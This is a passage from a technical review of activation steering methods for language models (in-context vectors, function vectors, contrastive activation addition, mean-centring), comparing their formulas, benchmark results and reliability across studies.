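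Descriptions of the in-context vector method agree that it acts at all layers but differ on which activations it changes. In a direct comparison with function vectors, Brumley, Kwon and colleagues (2024) added the vector to the residual stream at every token, citing the 2023 paper (*Comparing Bottom-Up and Top-Down Steering Approaches on In-Context Learning Tasks*). According to Panickssery and colleagues, the 2023 method steers the attention activations instead.

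The disagreement matters little for the addition alone, because a vector added to the heads' outputs still enters the residual stream just before the feed-forward block. It matters more for the rescaling, because preserving the length of the attention output is a different constraint from preserving the length of the whole residual stream. Later papers by the original group use the term "latent states" of each layer, which fits the residual stream better but isn't conclusive.

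### Uses in style, safety and image description

The 2023 paper used in-context vectors to make text less toxic and to change its style and formatting, for example by capitalizing first letters. Hazra and colleagues applied the method to safety. They built a vector from about 30 harmful questions, each paired with a harmful answer and a safe one. On AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests, the vector lowered the success rate of attacks from 19.8% to 14.6% in Llama 2 7B Chat and from 61.0% to 44.2% in Mistral 7B Instruct.

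Hazra and colleagues also tried a weight-space task vector, the kind Ilharco and colleagues introduced. They fine-tuned a model on harmful answers, kept the largest changes to its weights and subtracted them from the original model. This brought the rates down to 12.9% and 39.8%, and adding the in-context vector brought them down further, to 6.2% and 24.2%. The in-context vector was the weaker of the two methods, beating the weight edit in two of ten comparisons across two models and five sets of harmful requests.

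The four researchers who introduced in-context vectors later extended the method to models that describe images. In *Reducing Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models via Latent Space Steering* (2024), Liu, Ye and colleagues started from 50 accurate captions and had a GPT model write versions with errors. Adding the principal direction of the differences at every layer of the language model lowered a sentence-level measure of invented objects from 51.0 to 41.0 in LLaVA-1.5. Adding a second vector, which makes the image features more stable, lowered it further to 35.8. The paper lists their 2023 method under representation engineering, the family of steering methods named by Zou and colleagues.

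*Revis* (2026), a later paper on the same problem, reports that the method reduces hallucinations but also lowers scores on MM-Vet, a test of general reasoning about images. The paper attributes the drop to vectors that mix visual information with the model's expectations from text alone, and reports that performance collapses when steering with such vectors at high strengths.

*Fractional Reasoning* drops the task examples. Each of its pairs contains the same mathematics problem twice, once after an instruction to give detailed steps and once after an instruction to answer directly. It otherwise follows the 2023 method, including the principal direction, the addition to every token and the rescaling. Liu and colleagues sampled answers at 20 different strengths and took a majority vote. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct averaged 56.0% across three benchmarks this way, compared with 52.6% when the vote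 used the same number of ordinary answers. They attribute part of the benefit to the greater variety among the answers, so the result doesn't show that any single strength makes the model reason better.

### Function vectors and in-context vectors on the same tasks

All these tests compare in-context vectors with an unmodified model or with other safety and prompting methods, but Brumley and colleagues compared them with function vectors, mostly on Llama 2 7B Chat. Their functional tasks, where the model has to map an input to a particular output, were antonyms, synonyms, capitalization and capitals of countries. Their behavioral tasks, where the model has to change its tone, were detoxification and turning negative reviews into positive ones. They also ran detoxification on the plain Llama 2 7B model.

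GPT-4 wrote the pairs for the behavioral tasks, 1,057 for detoxification and 1,000 for sentiment. On functional tasks, an answer counted as correct if its first word matched the expected answer's. On behavioral tasks, a classifier judged whether the text was safe, for detoxification, or positive, for sentiment. The tests also measured generation entropy, which falls as a text becomes repetitive.

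Brumley and colleagues tuned only the in-context vectors. They tried different strengths and numbers of example pairs, and reported the best version for each task. They left the function vectors at their original settings, with 20 heads and a single insertion at layer 11, because varying their strength produced incoherent text.

Function vectors did better on all four functional tasks, even though only the other method had been tuned, which makes those results more convincing. On the behavioral tasks, the tuned method did better, and it is harder to tell how much of its lead came from the tuning.

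The paper's appendix gives the most detailed figures. The in-context vectors come from one of two kinds of text pairs. A plain pair is just the input and the output, such as "apple" and "Apple". In a question-and-answer pair, both texts put the input after "Q:", but one follows it with the correct output and the other with a random string of one to five words.

| Task and measure | No vector | Function vector | In-context vector |
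|---|---|---|---|
| Capitalization, accuracy (plain pairs) | 28.8% | 97.1% | 25.9% |
| Capitalization, accuracy (question-and-answer pairs) | 28.8% | 97.1% | 66.5% |
| Sentiment, positive texts (question-and-answer pairs) | 23.8% | 15.4% | 86.5% |
| Sentiment, generation entropy | 3.52 | 3.45 | 2.37 |
| Detoxification, safe texts (question-and-answer pairs) | 67.2% | 40.5% | 96.2% |
| Detoxification, generation entropy | 3.49 | 3.06 | 2.74 |

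Switching from plain pairs to question-and-answer pairs raised the in-context vector's accuracy on capitalization by about 40 points without much effect on fluency. With plain pairs, the vector captures how a capitalized word differs from a lowercase one, while with question-and-answer pairs it captures how a right answer differs from a random one after the same question. The second difference is close to the contrast between intact and shuffled demonstrations that researchers use to find function-vector heads. The in-context vector got better at a precise task when its examples looked more like demonstrations, but it remained far behind the function vector.

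### What the high sentiment score leaves out

The generated texts are less impressive than the 86.5% for sentiment suggests. Brumley and colleagues found that question-and-answer pairs could severely degrade the model's language on behavioral tasks, even at low steering strengths. Given a toxic sentence, a steered Pythia model mostly repeated the label "A:". In a better example, Llama 2 answered a complaint about a car rental with "great deals, friendly and knowledgeable staff, highly recommended!"

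To keep broken text out of the scores, the researchers graded only outputs with a generation entropy above 2.0, and included only vectors for which at least 60% of outputs passed. The 86.5% figure may therefore leave out as many as two in five outputs, and the average entropy of 2.37 suggests that many of the rest were repetitive. A text can also score as safe on detoxification simply because it has no meaningful content.

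Plain pairs gave much better fluency but somewhat weaker steering. Brumley and colleagues used these pairs for their main results, in which in-context vectors still beat function vectors on both behavioral tasks. However, the effect on sentiment varied widely depending on which pairs were used to make the vector, even when the strength and number of pairs were the same.

The function vectors' losses aren't equally reliable either. The drop in positive texts from 23.8% to 15.4% is larger than the variation between runs, about two points. On detoxification, the function vectors' average of 40.5% had a spread of 33 points, so it is a poor guide to how a typical function vector would perform.

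### Whether traits lack the heads that tasks have

To explain the split, Brumley and colleagues added up the average indirect effects of the 20 most influential heads for each task. The total was high for capitals of countries, where function vectors work well, and low for detoxification, where they don't. Across tasks, the total correlated strongly with how well function vectors performed. They interpret this to mean that a few heads carry precise functions, while broad behaviors depend on more heads, and perhaps on parts of the model outside attention.

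A low total could also come from the test itself, because it measures the probability of one correct answer and a polite rewording has no single correct first word. Shuffling the outputs also doesn't hide these tasks. If every output in the prompt is polite, the model can still infer the tone after shuffling, so patching a head has no missing information to restore. A fairer test would compare polite outputs with rude or neutral ones, as steering research does.

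The English-to-French function vector, which made GPT-J keep writing in French, also gives a reason to doubt that heads carry only precise functions.

Function vectors performed poorly partly because of where Brumley and colleagues inserted them. Moving the insertion from a third of the way through the model to a later middle layer raised average performance on the behavioral tasks by 10.36%, and inserting the vector at two middle layers raised it by up to 21.36%. But every change of location lowered accuracy on functional tasks, and fluency began to collapse when they inserted the vector at more than two layers.

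Brumley and colleagues conclude that function vectors contain some information about behavior, and that the mechanisms for broad traits may lie in later layers. But using two layers also means adding the vector twice, so some of the gain from using two layers may come from the greater strength, which they had not otherwise tuned.

In-context vectors got worse whenever the researchers restricted them to fewer layers, which shows how much the two methods differ beyond their examples. Function vectors use selected attention heads and act on the last token at a single layer, while in-context vectors use the whole state and act on all tokens at every layer. The tasks differ too. Functional tasks need one word that matches exactly, while behavioral tasks need a sentence that satisfies a classifier.

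The experiment supports only the conclusion that, with their usual settings in Llama 2 7B Chat, function vectors are better for short, exact answers and in-context vectors are better at changing tone. In-context vectors also often make the text less fluent. The experiment doesn't show that heads carry tasks while directions in the whole state carry traits. Testing that would require changing one feature at a time. *Steerable but Not Decodable* uses one of the combinations missing from this experiment, applying a vector made by contrast to precise tasks. It subtracts the average state on zero-shot prompts from the average state on prompts with demonstrations, then adds the result at the last token.

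### Questions about images

Another comparison gives a different ranking. Peng and colleagues tested task vectors, function vectors and in-context vectors on IDEFICS-9B, a model that answers questions about images, and call all of them in-context vectors. They searched for the best layer for task and function vectors. These are the accuracies on two sets of questions, the second of which requires outside knowledge:

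| Method | VQAv2 | OKVQA |
|---|---|---|
| No demonstrations | 29.3% | 30.5% |
| 32 demonstrations | 56.2% | 48.5% |
| Task vector | 43.7% | 32.7% |
| Function vector | 30.2% | 31.0% |
| In-context vector | 34.8% | 30.6% |
| Learned vectors | 58.5% | 50.1% |

On image questions, function vectors barely improve on the model without demonstrations, and in-context vectors beat them on VQAv2. Task vectors do better than either on both datasets. The answers to these questions are short and exact, so function vectors should have done best if precision were what mattered. Image questions require several skills, such as counting and naming objects, and Peng and colleagues argue that one vector can't capture them all.

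Their own method weakens this argument. It also adds one fixed vector at each layer, as in-context vectors do, but learns the vectors from 8,000 question-answer pairs. The vectors are trained to make the model answer as it does with 32 random demonstrations and also to predict the true answers. They outperform actual demonstrations, so fixed vectors can help with a mixed task. The other methods' weakness seems to come more from how they find the vector than from using a fixed one. The comparison with demonstrations isn't quite fair, however, because training on the true answers gives the learned vectors information that a prompt with 32 demonstrations doesn't contain.

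### Function and task vectors in 36 models

Both comparisons used only a few models. In *Steering off Course* (ACL 2025), Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues tested function and task vectors on up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. They used 11 simple tasks, including antonyms, past tenses, capitals and translation, and measured how much of a model's accuracy with five demonstrations a vector could recover when the prompt had none.

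The table gives the share of all combinations of model and task in which the vector reached a given fraction of the five-demonstration accuracy:

| Vector | At least 50% | At least 75% | At least 90% | At least 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function vector, near-original settings | 47% | 37% | 20% | 12% |
| Function vector, full search | 76% | 68% | 52% | 28% |
| Task vector | 69% | 54% | 35% | 16% |

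For the first row, the researchers tried every layer and two numbers of heads. For the full search, they also tried up to 1,024 heads and strengths from 0.5 to 64. All rows are optimistic estimates because they report the best setting found. Even so, about a quarter of the combinations failed to reach half of the accuracy with demonstrations.

The first two rows show that tuning more than doubled the share of cases in which function vectors recovered 90% of the accuracy. This matters for the study by Brumley and colleagues, because leaving function vectors untuned can hide much of what they can do, at least on functional tasks. Brumley and colleagues got incoherent text when they varied the strength. This is compatible with the larger study, which checks only the most likely next token, because a strong vector could produce the right first word and still make the rest of the text incoherent.

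Da Silva and colleagues also found that a few heads aren't always enough for a task. In Mistral-v0.3 7B, the function vector for capitals didn't work until it was built from 128 heads, and it kept improving up to 512, half of all the heads in the model. Across models, translating into English worked best with few heads, while translating from English improved with 64 or 128. A low total effect for the top 20 heads may therefore mean that a model spreads the task over more heads, even one as precise as naming a capital.

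Function vectors worked better on average in models with further training after pretraining, such as chat models, but task vectors worked worse in them. Task vectors did reasonably well in all seven models tested with 13 billion parameters or more. Differences in architecture, such as the number of layers or heads, didn't explain the results.

### Contrastive vectors that push the wrong way

The most detailed reliability study of steering vectors is *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin and colleagues, 2024), which tested contrastive activation addition on Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat. It used 40 sets of multiple-choice questions, mostly about personality traits and opinions. Earlier work had reported average effects over many questions, but this study looked at each question separately.

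For every question, they compared the model's scores for the answer that shows the trait, $y_+$, and the one that doesn't, $y_-$. They measured the difference at seven steering coefficients between −1.5 and 1.5 and fitted a straight line:

$$\mathrm{logit}(y_+) - \mathrm{logit}(y_-) \approx s\,\alpha + c$$

The slope $s$ is the steerability. It is positive when the vector works as intended and negative when the vector pushes the model toward the opposite answer. The slopes varied widely within every set of questions, and in several sets almost half were negative. A vector can therefore have a positive average effect and still have the opposite effect on a large share of inputs.

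Some of this variation came from the answer format. On some sets, the vector worked better when the desired answer was A, and on others when it was B. Whether the desired answer was "Yes" or "No" made a similar difference. Tan and colleagues had balanced the letters and words when they built the vectors, so the usual precaution doesn't prevent the problem. In many sets, most of the variation remained unexplained.

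The vectors transferred reasonably well when the researchers changed the prompt, for example by adding an instruction to show or suppress the trait, but on average they had less effect than with the original prompt, especially in Qwen. Traits that were easy to steer with the original prompt were usually still easy to steer with the new one (rank correlation 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen). Vectors transferred less well when the unsteered model behaved differently under the two prompts, which is a drawback for steering a model toward something it doesn't normally do.

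Later work links the reliability of a vector to how well its training examples agree. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tried seven types of prompt for building the vectors. All had a positive effect on average, none was clearly the best, and all often had the opposite effect on single inputs. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) uses a measure called directional agreement:

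$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\cos(\delta_i, v)$$

where $\delta_i$ is the difference between the activations of pair $i$ and $v$ is the steering vector. If every pair differs in the same direction, the value is one. If the differences scatter, the value falls toward zero, and the average represents none of them well. Higher agreement goes with more effective steering.

### Similar and different failures

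Directional agreement is roughly comparable to the summed indirect effects in Brumley and colleagues' work. Steering vectors work best when the examples of a trait share a direction, and function vectors work best when a few heads account for a task. Either method can fail because the model's representation of the behavior isn't compact enough. But these are different kinds of compactness, since a task could have a clear direction in the residual stream even if a hundred heads contribute to it.

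Panickssery and colleagues found that large coefficients for steering vectors degraded the text their models wrote, and Brumley and colleagues found much the same when they strengthened function vectors. When Brumley and colleagues moved from question-and-answer prompts to ordinary sentences, both function vectors and in-context vectors lost accuracy. Function vectors still improved on the unmodified model in every task, but in-context vectors had little or no effect in some.

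Steering vectors and function vectors differ more clearly in whether their failures carry over from one model to another. Tan and colleagues found that the traits that were easy to steer in Llama were mostly easy to steer in Qwen too, with a rank correlation of 0.77, and concluded that steerability depends mainly on the set of questions. Da Silva and colleagues found almost no such consistency for function vectors, which could succeed at a task in one model and fail at it in a similar one. The exception was translation from English, which often caused trouble. The steering result comes from only two models, though, and a wider test might show the same irregularity.

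It is also unclear whether function vectors move the model's output in the wrong direction on individual inputs as often as steering vectors do. Da Silva and colleagues report accuracy for each task, which can't distinguish a vector that has no effect on half the inputs from one that helps on some and hurts on others. The function vector that made Llama 2's reviews less positive shows that such reversals can happen, at least on average over a task.

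## Whether the vectors are built by the same formula

A test of one whole method against another can't show which of their many differences produced the result. Writing all the methods in one notation makes it possible to compare the differences one at a time. Most of them fit this template:

$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} + c\,(\mu_+ - \mu_-)$$

Here $\mu_+$ is an average activation over examples with the wanted property, $\mu_-$ is an average over examples without it, and $c$ is the steering coefficient. Each method chooses the two sets of examples, the part of the model to read, the layers and tokens to change, and the coefficient:

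| Method | Positive data | Negative data | Part read | Layers and tokens changed | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task vector | One prompt with demonstrations and a dummy query | The current prompt | Whole state, last token | One layer, last token | 1 |
| Layer average | Prompts with demonstrations | None | Whole state, last token | One layer, last token | 1 |
| Function vector | Prompts with demonstrations | None | Selected heads, last token | One layer, last token | Usually 1 |
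| Activation Addition | One prompt, such as "Love" | One prompt, such as "Hate" | Whole state, every token | One layer, first tokens | Tuned |
| Contrastive activation addition | Questions with the answer letter for the behavior | The same questions with the other letter | Whole state, answer letter | One layer, all tokens after the user's prompt | Tuned |
| Inference-time intervention | True answers | False answers | Selected heads | Each head's own layer, every generated token | Tuned, times a standard deviation |
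| In-context vector | Texts with the property | Paired texts without it | Whole state, last token, every layer | Every layer, every token | Tuned |

Contrastive activation addition and persona vectors fit the template exactly. Activation Addition uses the same formula with one prompt on each side. Inference-time intervention applies the formula to each attention head separately. The layer average and the function vector have no negative data, so their $\mu_-$ is zero.

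The coefficient is a smaller difference than it may seem, because researchers can multiply a function vector by any number too.

In-context vectors fit only approximately, even apart from the rescaling at the end. They use the first principal direction of the paired differences, $\delta_i$, instead of the average difference, $\bar\delta$. The quantity that this direction maximizes has two parts:

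$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}(u\cdot\delta_i)^2 = (u\cdot\bar\delta)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(u\cdot\delta_i)$$

If the pairs mostly agree, the first part dominates and $u$ points along the average difference. If they disagree, the second part can dominate. For example, two pairs with differences $(1, 3)$ and $(1, -3)$ have an average of $(1, 0)$, but their principal direction is $(0, 1)$, at a right angle to it. An in-context vector is therefore close to a difference of means only when its examples are consistent.

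### Replacement in the same notation

A task vector overwrites the state at the last token, while all the other methods add to it. Replacement still fits the template if the negative example is the current prompt itself:

$$\mathbf{h}' = \theta(S) = \mathbf{h} + 1\cdot\big(\theta(S) - \mathbf{h}\big)$$

The subtraction happens during the run and cancels anything that $\theta(S)$ and $\mathbf{h}$ have in common. A method that adds $\theta(S)$ without subtracting would put the common part into the state twice.

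### From a contrast to a function vector

Suppose a steering researcher wanted a vector for antonyms. The natural choice would be to use prompts with correct demonstrations as positive data and shuffled-label prompts as negative data. Let a bar mark an average over the correct prompts and a tilde an average over the shuffled ones, always at the last token. Unrolling the layer equation for both averages and subtracting gives

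$$\Delta_\ell = \bar{\mathbf{h}}_\ell - \tilde{\mathbf{h}}_\ell = \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\Big[(\bar m_k - \tilde m_k) + \sum_{j=1}^{J}(\bar a_{kj} - \tilde a_{kj})\Big]$$

Both kinds of prompt end in the same token, so the token's starting vector cancels out. This leaves a difference for each feed-forward block and each attention head up to layer $\ell$.

A function vector is the sum of $\bar a_{kj}$ over the selected heads, $\mathcal{A}$. Adding and subtracting the shuffled average of each head splits it into two parts:

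$$v_t = \sum_{(k,j)\in\mathcal{A}}(\bar a_{kj} - \tilde a_{kj}) \;+ \sum_{(k,j)\in\mathcal{A}}\tilde a_{kj}$$

The first sum is part of the steering vector $\Delta_\ell$ if the selected heads lie at or below layer $\ell$. The second sum is a baseline, the average output of the same heads when the demonstrations don't show the task. So a function vector leaves out the feed-forward blocks and most of the heads, and it includes a baseline that a steering vector would subtract. It can also include heads from above the layer where it is added.

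The step that selects the heads does include the missing subtraction. When Todd and colleagues patch a head to measure its indirect effect, they in effect add $\bar a_{kj} - a_{kj}(\tilde p)$ to the residual stream. A head that writes the same vector after every prompt has an indirect effect of zero, because the replacement changes nothing. Selection therefore excludes heads that contribute only to the baseline. But a selected head may write a large constant vector as well as information about the task, and the function vector includes both.

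### How a common offset can hide the task

A toy example with two numbers per activation shows why the baseline could matter. Suppose the first number is about 10 for any text, and the second encodes the task, as 2 for antonyms and −2 for capitals. The average states after demonstrations are $(10, 2)$ and $(10, -2)$. Their cosine similarity is 0.92, although their task values are opposite. Subtracting the general average, $(10, 0)$, leaves $(0, 2)$ and $(0, -2)$, which have a similarity of −1.

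Now take a zero-shot prompt whose last token has the state $(10, 0)$ and try to make the model give an antonym:

| Intervention | New state | Second number divided by first |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the state with the antonym average | (10, 2) | 0.20 |
| Add the antonym average minus the general average | (10, 2) | 0.20 |
| Add the antonym average | (20, 2) | 0.10 |

Transformers rescale the state before each attention or feed-forward step reads it, so the ratio matters more than the size of either number. Adding the raw average halves the ratio. Increasing the coefficient can't make up for this, because the ratio becomes

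$$\frac{2c}{10 + 10c}$$

which stays below 0.20 for every positive $c$. With the general average subtracted, the ratio is $2c/10$ and keeps growing.

A common offset could therefore explain why whole states worked better when Hendel and colleagues replaced the state than when Todd and colleagues added to it.

### Subtracting the average of general text

Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring*, tested this idea two months after the first function-vector paper. They write an activation from a set of similar texts as

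$$x_i = \alpha_i f + b + \nu_i$$

where $f$ is the direction for the behavior that the texts share, $b$ is an offset common to all the model's activations, and $\nu_i$ is whatever is peculiar to one text. Averaging over many texts removes the $\nu_i$ but leaves $b$. To remove that as well, they subtract the average activation on a sample of ordinary training text.

The offset was easy to see in GPT-2 XL. Decoded with the logit lens, the model's average layer-29 activations on fantasy, on science-fiction and on sports stories all gave the same five top words, beginning with "unthinkable" and "enormous". After the subtraction, the fantasy vector gave "enchanted" and "mystical", the science-fiction vector "humankind" and "interstellar", and the sports vector "victorious" and "triumph".

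They then applied the subtraction to Todd and colleagues' layer average, using the same six tasks and zero-shot test. At layer 15 of GPT-J, accuracy rose from 29.2% to 45.7%. Most of the gain came from capitals and French translation, with small improvements on the other four tasks. At some layers the subtraction didn't help. How far the activations were offset from zero didn't predict which layers would benefit, so a common offset is at best part of the explanation.

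Jorgensen and colleagues suggest that methods built from opposing prompts may already remove the offset unintentionally. The template supports this, since subtracting "Hate" from "Love" cancels $b$ if both contain it. Subtracting the general average also removes the offset, and it can be done when a behavior has no obvious opposite, as with story genres or naming capitals. It also worked in a case where an opposite exists. In GPT-2 Small, a vector from affectionate texts minus the general average made continuations of toxic comments less toxic than "Love" minus "Hate" did.

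### Subtracting prompts without demonstrations

The choice of negative data also determines what the vector contains besides the task. Subtracting activations on general text leaves the effects of the prompt's layout. Subtracting zero-shot prompts with the same layout removes those effects but leaves whatever the model represents about having seen demonstrations. Shuffled-label prompts are the closest match, but they still convey part of some tasks, so subtracting them may remove information the model needs to do the task from a zero-shot prompt.

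*Steerable but Not Decodable* uses zero-shot prompts as the negative data, with 15 examples on each side. The study covers 12 tasks and base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B. Each task has eight templates, from sentences such as "The opposite of {X} is" to symbolic forms such as "antonym({X}) =". The main question is whether a vector extracted with one template works with the other seven. These are average accuracies for the base Llama model:

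| Task | Same template | Different template |
|---|---|---|
| Antonym | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Country to capital | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| English to Spanish | 0.83 | 0.66 |
| Past tense | 0.89 | 0.79 |
| Plural | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| Capitalize | 0.41 | 0.35 |

Changing the template usually lowered accuracy by less than ten points. Accuracy fell most for Spanish translation, mainly because a few of its templates produced poor vectors to begin with. Transfer between two similar templates, such as two questions, was no better than transfer between a question and a symbolic form. The cosine similarity between two vectors was also a poor predictor of whether one could replace the other. Beyond the effect of the task, it explained at most 1.1 percentage points of the variation in accuracy.

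The transfer is less impressive than it looks because every template includes a word that identifies the task, such as "antonym", which the model can use without any vector. The positive and negative prompts both name the task, so the subtraction may cancel part of the task's representation and leave mostly a signal to answer in the demonstrated form. Tasks that the models already did well with zero-shot prompts were the easiest to steer (correlations of 0.72 to 0.87), which fits this reading. Todd and colleagues use bare queries, so their vectors have to supply more of the information about the task.

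The study also applied the logit lens to zero-shot runs without a vector, to see whether the correct answer appeared among the ten highest-scoring words at any layer. It counted a method as successful on a task if its accuracy exceeded 10%. Both methods succeeded in 58 of the 72 combinations of task and model, only steering succeeded in ten, and only the lens succeeded in three. On capitals in the base Llama model, steering reached an accuracy of 0.88 with the vector at layer 4, while the lens never exceeded 0.056.

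The lens may miss information that a better decoder would find. Learned corrections for each layer's scale and offset closed only one of 14 such gaps. A small neural network trained to read the activations recovered the answer in five of the ten cases where steering worked and the plain lens failed. In the other five, none of the decoders found it.

The vectors themselves decoded mostly to fragments such as "deo" and "aday". On average, fewer than 4% of their top 50 words were correct outputs for the task. Some of Todd and colleagues' function vectors, such as the one for capitals, did decode to sensible words. The difference could come from the subtraction, the newer models or the earlier layers, since the study didn't compare the two formulas on the same model.

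### Subtracting what a head normally writes

Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, made that comparison while keeping the function vector's focus on heads. They first measure how much attention each head pays, on average over a large sample of web text, from one kind of token to another. Combining these averages with the average vectors that the head reads from each kind of token gives an expected output, $\hat a_{\ell j}$, for any current token. The relevant token here is the colon before the answer. For each task, they compute

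$$r_{\ell j} = \bar a^{\,t}_{\ell j} - \hat a_{\ell j}$$

This deviation can serve two purposes. Its length gives a way to rank heads without any patching, since a head that behaves unusually on the task's prompts may be carrying the task. The deviations of the selected heads can also replace their raw averages in the sum. Adler and colleagues tested all four combinations on Gemma-2 2B, with 120 zero-shot queries per task:

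| Task | Heads chosen by indirect effect: raw / deviation | Heads chosen by deviation: raw / deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Antonym | 0.57 / 0.82 | 0.79 / 0.76 |
| Country to capital | 0.91 / 0.91 | 0.01 / 0.01 |
| Past tense | 0.47 / 0.87 | 0.96 / 0.93 |
| Country to language | 0.27 / 0.40 | 0.40 / 0.37 |
| Country to currency | 0.07 / 0.38 | 0.00 / 0.00 |
| English to French | 0.00 / 0.10 | 0.38 / 0.26 |

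The subtraction raised accuracy by 20 points on average when heads were chosen by indirect effect, the standard function-vector recipe, but lowered it by about four points when they were chosen by deviation. So whether the baseline in the function vector's formula reduces accuracy depends on which heads are used.

The choice of heads made a larger difference. Only two or three of the ten heads in each set were the same. Heads chosen by deviation failed completely on capitals and currencies, but did much better than the others on French.

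Adler and colleagues also report zero accuracy on capitals when they ranked heads by the size of their raw outputs, with nothing subtracted. They conclude that the subtraction is essential for finding the right heads. The capitals result is weak support for this, because heads ranked with the subtraction did little better, scoring 0.01 in the main test and about 0.20 in a version that added each head's vector at its own layer.

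In GPT-J, the subtraction had no visible effect. With the ten heads that Todd and colleagues published, raw averages scored 0.86 on antonyms and deviations scored 0.85. Both scored 0.76 on capitals and 1.00 on past tenses. The heads chosen by deviation scored about the same.

### Which heads to read and where to add their outputs

The indirect effect is slow to compute because it needs a separate run for every head and prompt. *Fast & Faithful Function Vectors* (Pham, Segeler and colleagues, 2026) replaces it with relevance propagation, which starts from the score of the correct answer and passes shares of that score backward through the network, so a single backward pass rates all the heads. A head ranks highly if the answer depends on its attention to the words that define the task, such as "country" in "Predict the country of the capital city".

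On three instruction-tuned models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, relevance propagation processed about 1,340 samples per minute, compared with three for the indirect effect. When the researchers used one set of 20 heads for all tasks, the heads selected by relevance propagation also gave higher accuracy, by up to 19 points. Tasks such as translation and capitalization worked only with these heads. But when the researchers selected heads separately for each task, the indirect effect did about as well, so its weakness may come from averaging over tasks.

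Pham and colleagues also changed where the outputs go. Their distributed version adds each head's average at its own layer:

$$\mathbf{h}'_k = \mathbf{h}_k + \sum_{j:\,(k,j)\in\mathcal{A}} \bar a^{\,t}_{kj}$$

This was better in all three models and with both ways of choosing heads, by up to 16 points. After the sentence "I love Yellowstone National Park", the smallest model kept writing in English when given the standard vector for Spanish. With the new heads and the distributed insertion, the model switched to Spanish, but it asked about the park instead of translating the sentence.

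These vectors came from written instructions such as "Find the antonym", so the results might not carry over to vectors built from demonstrations. There is evidence that the insertion result does. Adler and colleagues used demonstrations, and in Gemma-2 2B, adding each vector at its head's own layer raised average accuracy from 0.44 to 0.57. Todd and colleagues had found little difference overall in GPT-J, where the distributed version did worse on French and better on past tenses. GPT-J may be unusual in losing little accuracy from the shortcut.

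Different selection rules pick different heads, even when the heads are in the same layers. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) ranks heads by their indirect effect and, separately, by how consistently they represent a concept across prompt formats. When up to 20 top heads are taken from each ranking, the two sets share almost no heads. So the heads that represent a task most consistently are mostly not the ones that make the model perform it.

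### Which differences matter in practice

The GPT-J results allow an estimate of how much the subtraction and the head selection each contribute. In Todd and colleagues' tests, the layer average at layer 9 scored 48 points below the function vector. Jorgensen and colleagues' results suggest that moving the layer average to layer 15 would close about 20 points of that gap and subtracting the general mean about 16 more, which leaves about 12 for selecting heads. This split is approximate, because the figures come from two papers and Todd and colleagues didn't look for the function vector's best layer in that test.

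Selecting heads and subtracting the baseline can each remove the offset, so doing one leaves less for the other to remove. This helps explain why the subtraction improved the layer average in GPT-J but not the sum of selected heads. In Gemma-2, the selected heads evidently still wrote a sizable baseline, and subtracting it helped. Leaving out the subtraction is a mistake for a vector made from the whole state and added to another state, but whether a function vector needs it should be checked in each model.

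Changing the examples can matter more than any of these changes to the formula. Brumley and colleagues gained 40 points for in-context vectors on capitalization by rewriting the example pairs and leaving the formula unchanged. The choice of heads can matter even more, as the scores of 0.91 and 0.01 on capitals show. The template allows any examples and any set of heads, which is why so many methods fit it.

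The changes made to function vectors in 2026 bring them close to an earlier formula from steering research. In one version, Adler and colleagues select attention heads, subtract a baseline from each head's average output and add the difference back at that head's own layer. Li and colleagues followed the same steps in inference-time intervention, published in June 2023, four months before the first paper on function vectors. But Li and colleagues compared true and false answers, while Adler and colleagues compare demonstrations and ordinary text. Li and colleagues also chose heads by how well a classifier could tell true from false answers using each head's output.

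## Whether demonstrations and steering vectors act through the same mechanism

A formula specifies how to make a vector and where to add it, but not what the later layers do with the result. Two vectors made with the same formula can therefore produce the same output by different routes. Suppose two vectors each make a model answer "cold" after "hot". One might cause the middle layers to look up an antonym, while the other only raises the score of "cold" and would do so after "big" as well. Testing both vectors on "big" would reveal that difference, but other differences don't affect the answers. For example, demonstrations could retrieve antonyms through one set of attention heads and a steering vector through another. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026) bases its tests on this distinction.

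A route here is the series of components and intermediate values between an intervention and the output. Demonstrations and a steering vector share a route only if both change the same internal quantity, which represents the task or trait, and later layers use the new value in the same way in both cases.

### One equation for examples and steering

The most developed case for a common mechanism is *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*. It treats the model as weighing two hypotheses: $c$, that it should answer as a certain persona would, and $c'$, that it should not. By Bayes' rule, the odds after a context $x$ are

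$$\log\frac{p(c\mid x)}{p(c'\mid x)} = \log\frac{p(c)}{p(c')} + \log\frac{p(x\mid c)}{p(x\mid c')}$$

The first term on the right is the prior, which measures how strongly the model favors the persona before any examples. The second is the evidence from the examples. The paper's central claim is that demonstrations add evidence and steering shifts the prior.

An ideal reasoner would gain the same amount of evidence from every example that fits the persona. Language models gain less from each additional example as the context grows. A discount factor of $N^{-\alpha}$ accounts for this, so the total evidence from $N$ examples is proportional to $N^{1-\alpha}$.

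The steering term depends on the linear representation hypothesis. If the log-odds are a linear function of the activation, $w\cdot\mathbf{h}$ plus a constant, then adding a vector $v$ with strength $m$ gives

$$w\cdot(\mathbf{h}+mv) = w\cdot\mathbf{h} + m\,(w\cdot v)$$

The last term doesn't depend on the prompt, which is why the researchers describe steering as a change of prior. Putting the two parts together gives

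$$\log\frac{p(c\mid x)}{p(c'\mid x)} = a\,m + b + \gamma N^{1-\alpha}$$

The researchers fit four parameters. The shift per unit of steering strength is $a$, and $b$ is the log-odds with no steering and no examples. The weight of the evidence is $\gamma$, and $\alpha$ determines how quickly further examples lose value. (This $\alpha$ is not the steering coefficient, whose role belongs to $m$.)

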